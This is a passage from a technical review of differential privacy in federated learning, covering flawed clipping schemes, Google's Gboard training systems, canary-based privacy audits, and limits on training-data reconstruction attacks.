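*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026) uses none of the privacy budget to choose its clipping threshold. In each layer, a client clips every record's gradient to the exact median of its records' gradient lengths, then adds Laplace noise in proportion to that median. The privacy proof holds for a given median, but the median depends on the records.

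Suppose a client has 50 records with gradients of length 0.1, 50 with gradients of length 10, and one more record. The median length is 0.1 if the last gradient is short and 10 if it is long, so that one record changes the noise by a factor of 100. Suppose also that the layer has a single weight and the first 100 gradients cancel in pairs. At ε = 0.1, an observer should correctly guess whether the last gradient is short or long at most 52.5 per cent of the time, but can do so about 97 per cent of the time from the size of the released number.

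The value 0.1 is also the budget for one layer in one round. Their training takes 2,270 rounds, so the total is at least 227 under the addition rule they use. They tested the scheme on a linear regression with three weights, which is weak evidence of how it would work on large models.

In *PAC-DP* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the server simulates training on public or synthetic data with many combinations of ε and C, then fits a curve that gives the best C for each ε. During real training, the clip norm stays at this value for the first 60 per cent of rounds, then declines to a tenth of it on a fixed schedule. This choice doesn't depend on the clients' data, so it uses none of the privacy budget, but C may be a poor fit if the public data differ from theirs.

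PAC-DP adds too little noise for its stated guarantee. Zhou and colleagues protect against replacing one record in a batch of B, but they take the sensitivity of the average gradient to be C/B instead of 2C/B, so the true μ can be twice as large as they assume.

### Google's keyboard models

In Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), Xu and colleagues report that Google developed federated learning for Gboard in 2017 and added formal privacy guarantees in 2022. They give the settings of more than twenty models, which suggest the next word or re-rank candidate words during typing. The models have 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, and Google pretrained them on public web pages. Each round of private training used a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones. The British English next-word model used a clip norm of C = 5.

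The guarantee covers all the data on one device, which is all of a user's data if they have only one device. The server adds the noise, so the guarantee protects against people who see the models, but not against Google's server. For two models, secure aggregation also hid individual updates from the server, but the server still saw their exact sums.

Xu and colleagues chose large rounds because more noise can be added to the sum when more clients take part, without hurting accuracy. They found that accuracy was about the same with 500 clients and z = 0.54 as with 6,500 clients and z = 7, since the noise on the average is nearly equal. The larger round has 13 times as much noise on the sum, which divides μ for a single round by 13. But each client then has to take part up to 13 times as often, so with independent noise, μ for the whole run falls only by a factor of about √13, or 3.6.

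These guarantees come from Google's algorithm, DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise across rounds instead of relying on random selection of phones. Google cannot ensure random selection because phones take part only when they are charging and on an unmetered connection.

The model after t rounds depends on the sum of all updates up to then. With independent noise, each round adds new noise to this sum, so the noise variance after 1,023 rounds is 1,023σ². DP-FTRL arranges the rounds in a binary tree and adds one noise vector to the total of each block of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more rounds. The server can then get the sum of 1,023 rounds by adding only ten blocks. In a tree of 1,024 rounds, each update belongs to 11 blocks, so for a phone that takes part once, each block needs 11 times the variance for the same guarantee. In effect, later rounds cancel part of the noise from earlier ones, and the sum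 has a noise variance of 110σ², which makes its noise about a third as long as with independent noise.

A phone that takes part more often reveals more, especially if its rounds are close together. Google therefore makes each phone wait up to six days between rounds. For a Spanish next-word model, a longer wait increased the smallest gap from 313 to 526 rounds and lowered the parameter ρ of zero-concentrated differential privacy from 0.81 to 0.35.

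The table lists four of the re-ranking models, with ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For Gaussian noise, ρ = μ²/2, so the μ column is √(2ρ).

| Language | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds for one phone | ρ | μ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6.63 million | 870 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 5.13 |
| French | 2.79 million | 1,300 | 4 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 7.31 |
| German | 3.24 million | 1,170 | 5 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 9.01 |
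| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 430 | 7 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 9.56 |

The Portuguese model has the weakest guarantee although it trained for the fewest rounds. With so few phones, the same ones had to take part again after as little as 54 rounds. Next-word models trained for up to 3,600 rounds, and their ρ ranged from 0.25 to 1.86.

In live tests, the seven re-ranking models cut the share of words that users had to correct by 0.7 to 2 per cent. Private next-word models for American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English were about as accurate as the non-private networks they replaced.

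### Training on trusted hardware

Google Research announced a different arrangement on 2 October 2026, in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. The paper of the same title, by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), describes how phones now encrypt their training data and upload it once, instead of training locally and uploading updates. The server does all the training inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that hide data from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running.

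The data therefore leave the phone, contrary to the original idea of federated learning, but the client still controls how they are used. Before uploading, the phone checks that Google has published the permitted training program in a public log. A key service, which also runs on trusted hardware, gives the decryption key only to that program. The program clips, adds the noise and releases only the noisy models. Outsiders can read the code to check that it does so.

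This combines the accuracy of central noise with protection from the server's operator, but users must trust the hardware instead. Daly and colleagues acknowledge known security limitations in current trusted hardware, and that an operator may learn something by observing a program's behaviour from outside.

Most of the privacy gain comes from scheduling. The old system had to use whichever phones were available. The new one has all the uploads before training starts, so it can use each upload equally often and space its uses as far apart as possible. It then optimises the correlation of the noise for this schedule, using a successor to the tree method. The table compares the two systems for an English model. The first three rows are for training over 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round, and the last two are for the models in a live test.

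| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds for one phone | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses of a phone's data | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| ρ of the model in the live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The live test had 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that users modified stayed about the same, while ρ fell to a third. The guarantee improved from μ = 1.13 to μ = 0.66. By the exact condition for Gaussian noise, ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ fell from about 7.5 to 4.1.

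The new system also reaches more people. In 38 days of training a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. So far, Google has used it only for models with up to 10 million weights. Larger models may need graphics processors inside the trusted environment.

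Trusted hardware can also run alongside secure aggregation. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) presents a Google system that uses both to collect statistics from devices.

The operator of the new training system can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, so the guarantee can't benefit from secret random selection. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or having the program request more uploads than it uses, which would lower ρ without changing the noise.

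## How close do real attacks come to the bounds?

Attacks come close to the bounds when the attacker has all the information the proofs assume. Attackers with less information do far worse, either because the noise hides more from them or because nobody has yet found the best attack.

### Turning detections into a lower bound on ε

An audit tests a privacy guarantee by attacking it. In the simplest version, the auditor trains a model many times, plants a known record or update (a canary) in half of the runs, and tries to tell from each release whether the canary was there. Under differential privacy, the rate of correct detections is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. The results therefore give a lower bound,

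ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ)/false-alarm rate).

*UniAud* (2025) states the same rule without the tiny δ. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that if the lower bound exceeds the ε a developer claims, the claim is probably wrong.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without, and the test flags 400 of the first group and 10 of the second. The detection rate is 40 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, so the formula gives ε ≥ ln 40 ≈ 3.7. Chance may have inflated this estimate. With 95 per cent confidence, the detection rate is at least 37 per cent and the false-alarm rate is at most 1.8 per cent, which lowers the bound to ε ≥ 3.0.

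If the release is known to leak information as the Gaussian mechanism does, the same counts give a higher lower bound on ε. Rates of 37 and 1.8 per cent require μ to be at least 1.76, which corresponds to ε = 8.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Part of the gap between measured and proved ε can therefore come from how the counts are converted to ε, even when the attack is the best possible. The number of runs also limits the measured value. Without the Gaussian assumption, a perfect attack on these 2,000 models would only show that ε is at least 5.6.

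Auditors can also overstate leakage if they try many thresholds for flagging a canary and report the highest ε from the same runs, because that ε is partly due to chance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) corrects this in a published audit of final models trained on CIFAR-10, whose estimates had nearly matched the proved ε. The best valid lower bound was 74 per cent smaller where the proved ε was 1, and 12 per cent smaller where it was 10.

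Audits can also find mistakes. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) plants 5,000 canaries in one training run and measures an ε that is 63 to 84 per cent of the proved value. Its audit detects the mistake in a program that clips to C but scales the noise for a clip norm of C/2, which doubles μ in every step. A well-chosen canary should also expose NbAFL's sensitivity error.

### A thousand canaries in a single run

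Training thousands of models is impractical when a federated system needs weeks and people's phones to train one. In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) audit a single training run using canaries that point in random directions.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other and to any fixed vector. If we rotate the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first one, the cosine of the angle between it and a random unit vector is the random vector's first entry. The squares of the random vector's d entries add up to 1, and all entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine has mean zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. With a million weights, the standard deviation is 0.001, and the cosine falls outside ±0.005 less than once in a million draws.

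Because the canaries are nearly orthogonal, each one is practically a separate test. The auditor also knows the cosine's distribution for a canary left out of training, so they don't need to train a model without it.

In a single release with a million weights, C = 1 and σ = 1.54, the noise has a length of about 1,540, so a canary of length 1 raises its own cosine with the release by 1/1,540, or 0.00065. This is 0.65 standard deviations, which equals C/σ, the μ of the release. One cosine is weak evidence, but the average over 1,000 canaries determines the shift to within about 5 per cent. In 50 simulations with these values, the estimated ε averaged 2.96, with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with an exact value of 3.0 at δ = 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 weights and 100 canaries, the standard deviation was 0.46. This audit is more accurate when the model has many weights, although private training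 is then less accurate.

In federated training, canary clients join rounds as real clients do, and each sends its own fixed random direction every time, scaled to the clip norm. If the observer sees only the final model, the auditor measures the cosine between each canary's direction and the final weights. If the observer sees every round, the auditor takes the largest cosine between the canary's direction and any round's change in the model. The maximum expected by chance depends on how training went, so the auditor compares it with the maximum for another 1,000 random directions that no client sent.

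Andrew and colleagues trained a next-word model with 4.1 million weights on posts from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Each of 341,000 clients took part in exactly one of 2,048 rounds. The canaries lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The last column of the table comes from a calculation, explained below, for the final model.

| Noise multiplier | Proved ε | Measured ε, every round seen | Measured ε, final model only | Calculated ε, final model only |
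|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 45,800 | 4.60 | – |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The measured values are estimates, made by fitting bell curves to the cosines and extrapolating far into their tails. One of them, 382, exceeds the proved upper limit of 300. A strict lower bound on ε from 1,000 canaries cannot exceed 6.24. For the row with a proved ε of 100, that bound was 5.05 when the auditor saw every round and 0.69 when it saw only the final model.

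The last row shows a large gap even for an auditor who sees every round. The proof assumes that the attacker knows which round the client joined, but this test searches all 2,048. The largest of 2,048 cosines is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above zero by chance, while a canary raises the cosine in its own round by at most 4.3 standard deviations. An attacker who knew the round would only have to distinguish 4.3 standard deviations from zero, which is much easier.

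For the final model, most of the gap comes from noise that the observer actually faces. A client that joins one round shifts the model once, but the final weights contain the noise of all 2,048 rounds. This combined noise is √2,048, or about 45, times as long as the noise of one round. If training neither amplifies nor dampens old changes, μ is about 45 times smaller than for someone who sees the client's round. The calculated values in the table follow from this, and the measured values are similar. The largest relative difference is in the last row, where the expected shift is only about three times the audit's random error.

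This agreement is not guaranteed, because Annamalai constructed losses that preserve the evidence from every round. The value of 4.60 without noise reflects how well the other clients' updates happened to hide a canary from an auditor who did not know those updates, so it does not show that clipping alone gives privacy.

A second experiment, on handwritten characters with a model of 1.2 million weights, gave similar results. The proved ε was 33.8, while the measured value was 17.9 from all rounds together and 1.2 from the final model alone. The estimates rose sharply when canaries took part in two, four or eight rounds. Repeated shifts in the same direction add up in the final model, so μ should grow in proportion to the number of rounds joined rather than to its square root.

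A measured ε can also be low because the test is poor. CANIFE, an earlier federated audit, measured an ε of 0.88 on a small image classifier with a proved ε of 34.5. Random canaries gave a statistical lower bound of 1.82 and an estimate of 6.8, so CANIFE's value was too low.

### Reconstructing the training data

Without noise, the best reconstruction attacks recover many pictures or sentences exactly.

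Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, study an attack by a curious client who sees only the broadcast models. In their main test, four other clients each trained Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, on 32 sentences from film reviews. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. When the four clients used 512 sentences in total, the attacker recovered about 41 per cent.

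With clipping alone, the attack still recovered 100 sentences, because clipping only rescales an update and the attack estimates the scale anyway. *CENSOR* (2025) also reports that clipping without noise often fails, since an attacker can estimate the clip norm from the lengths of the gradients.

Gaussian noise reduced the number of recovered sentences to zero at every level that Shrikanth and colleagues tested. A stronger attack might still succeed at the lowest of these levels. Their attack checks each word's part of the gradient separately and requires a close fit, whereas the best possible test would pool the evidence from all weights.

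Some attacks tolerate a little noise. *SPEAR++* (2025) reconstructs pictures from the gradients of fully connected networks. Without noise, it recovered batches of 150 pictures almost perfectly from a network with 4,000 neurons per layer. Its predecessor was too slow even for batches of 24. With gradients clipped to length 2 and very small noise, *SPEAR++* still produced good reconstructions for batches of 20 and 150.

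Larger batches make reconstruction harder in most tests. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026), one attack's error on CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 0.09 for batches of 32 to 0.48 for batches of 128, where 0 means the reconstruction looks identical to the original. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) attacks updates after clients have added noise, and succeeds mainly with small batches. The paper's explanation is that, under a fixed clip norm, each record can contribute less to the gradient in a larger batch.

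Adding enough noise to stop an attack can make the model much less accurate. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites tests in which noise with a variance of 0.01 on each weight prevented reconstruction but lowered accuracy by 10 per cent on photographs of faces and by 30 per cent on CIFAR-100. These figures do not carry over to other models, because the protection depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradients. The trade-off remains when clients train only a small adapter. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) attacks an image model that clients fine-tune with LoRA, and finds that as clipping and noise make the reconstructions worse, they also make the model less accurate.

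Researchers disagree about how realistic the threat is without noise. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that reconstruction is improbable for modern image models, even from a single image's gradient. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) finds that attacks become less effective with higher resolution, more complex networks and better-trained models, and that doubling the resolution hinders them more than doubling the batch size.

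Both results concern attacks that start from a guess and adjust it until its gradient matches the observed one. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, which recovers nearly whole batches, calculates the pictures directly. Earlier direct attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled all of the network's weights. That one method fails is therefore poor evidence that data are safe.

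### What noise makes impossible

Proved limits on reconstruction hold for every attack, including those that nobody has found yet. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who knows every record except one. Let κ be the attacker's best chance of guessing the missing record without seeing the model. If training had left this record out, the model would contain no information about it, and the chance would still be at most κ. With δ = 0, including the record can raise the probability of any outcome, and so of a correct guess, by at most a factor of e^ε. Hence

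chance of reconstruction ≤ κ · e^ε.

For example, a photograph may show a car whose number plate has four unknown digits, so κ is 1/10,000. At ε = 4.6, the attacker finds the right number at most 1 per cent of the time. The limit becomes useless at ε = 9.2, where it reaches 100 per cent. If the attacker has only two equally likely candidates, the limit reaches 100 per cent at ε = 0.7.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, derive a sharper limit from the noise itself. For Gaussian noise, when the record is used in every step, it is

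chance of reconstruction ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and μ covers all the steps together. This is the same formula that gives the detection rate of a membership attack with a false-alarm rate of κ. The table shows the limit for attackers with different numbers of equally likely candidates.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Best guess about participation is right | 10 candidates | 10,000 candidates | A trillion candidates |
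|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 69% | 39% | 0.3% | Below one in a billion |
| 2 | 10 | 84% | 76% | 4.3% | Below one in a million |
| 5 | 33 | 99% | 99.99% | 90% | 2.1% |

At μ = 5, an attacker can nearly always tell whether a known record was in the data, but can almost never pick an unknown record out of a trillion candidates. Detecting a known record only requires checking one direction for a shift, whereas reconstructing an unknown one requires comparing many candidates. The more candidates there are, the better the best wrong one fits the noise by chance. With n candidates, this chance fit is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so μ has to be roughly that large for reconstruction to succeed, or about 7.4 for a trillion candidates.

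The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of unknown values in a record. Balle and colleagues prove that if an attacker knows little more than the permitted range of the data, reconstruction almost never succeeds as long as ε grows more slowly than the number of values. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, κ · e^ε stays below 1 up to an ε of about 17,000. Real attackers know far more, because real pictures are much more predictable than random pixels. The car photograph also has 3,072 values, but an attacker who knows everything except the plate has only 10,000 candidates to consider.

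Hayes and colleagues also tested how close an attack can get to their limit. They gave the attacker every noisy gradient, all the other records and a list of ten candidates for the remaining record. The attacker picked the candidate whose gradient best matched the noisy ones over all steps. This attack nearly reached the limit at ε = 1, 10 and 100 on an image classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The gap between the attack's success and the limit widened for longer lists and larger ε.

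When the attacker had no list of candidates, their best attack began to work on handwritten digits at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and on CIFAR-10 between 1,000 and 10,000. A developer who cares only about reconstruction can therefore add less noise. In the fine-tuning experiment, accuracy was 62 per cent at ε = 1 and 89 per cent at ε = 10, compared with 94 per cent without privacy protection.

ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues trained for 100 steps at ε = 4 but varied the probability that a step used each record. When that probability was 1 per cent, the limit on the attack's success with ten candidates was about 20 per cent, and the attack succeeded 15 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, the figures were 35 and 32 per cent. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) calculates a limit on reconstruction risk from a training run's sampling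 rates and noise levels. Developers can reverse this calculation to find the σ that meets a chosen limit, instead of setting the noise by ε.

### Are the bounds pessimistic, or are the attacks weak?

When measured leakage is below the proved bound, the bound may cover a stronger observer than the real one, or a better attack might find more leakage. Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving an attacker the stronger observer's extra information one piece at a time. If the gap closes, the bound is accurate for an attacker with that information, and the earlier gap existed at least partly because the attacker lacked it.

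In the candidate-list experiment on reconstruction, knowing the candidates closes nearly the whole gap between the attack and the bound, so the bound is not loose for an attacker who has such a list. For detection, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier audits came within about 30 per cent of the proved ε for several kinds of observer, including some who saw only the final model. Selection bias inflated some of those results, especially at small ε.

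A weak attack can make a model look safe. Balle and colleagues trained a second network to use a classifier's final weights to reconstruct the one training picture the attacker lacked. With gradients clipped to length 1, noise stopped this attack even at large ε, with little loss of accuracy. But the attack also failed without noise if the attacker did not know the classifier's random starting weights, even when the second network was trained on five million models. When Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker all the gradients, the reconstruction error at large ε was orders of magnitude smaller than with an attack on the final weights.

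Modi and colleagues add a filter to private training that repeatedly scores each record with the current private model and leaves out the most unusual ones. The proved ε stays the same and accuracy hardly changes, but the measured ε falls to about zero. Most audits plant unusual records (canaries), such as a picture with a wrong label, and the filter removes these records. Modi and colleagues also designed canaries to get past the filter, and the measured ε was still lower than without it. They accept that either the filtered training really leaks less than the proof allows or the audits miss some of the leakage, and existing tests cannot determine which.

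Their strongest results assume that an attacker can plant a record but cannot choose its gradient, and sees only the final model. A developer who trains centrally can enforce both restrictions. In ordinary federated learning, clients compute their own updates and receive the intermediate models, so the server cannot rely on either.
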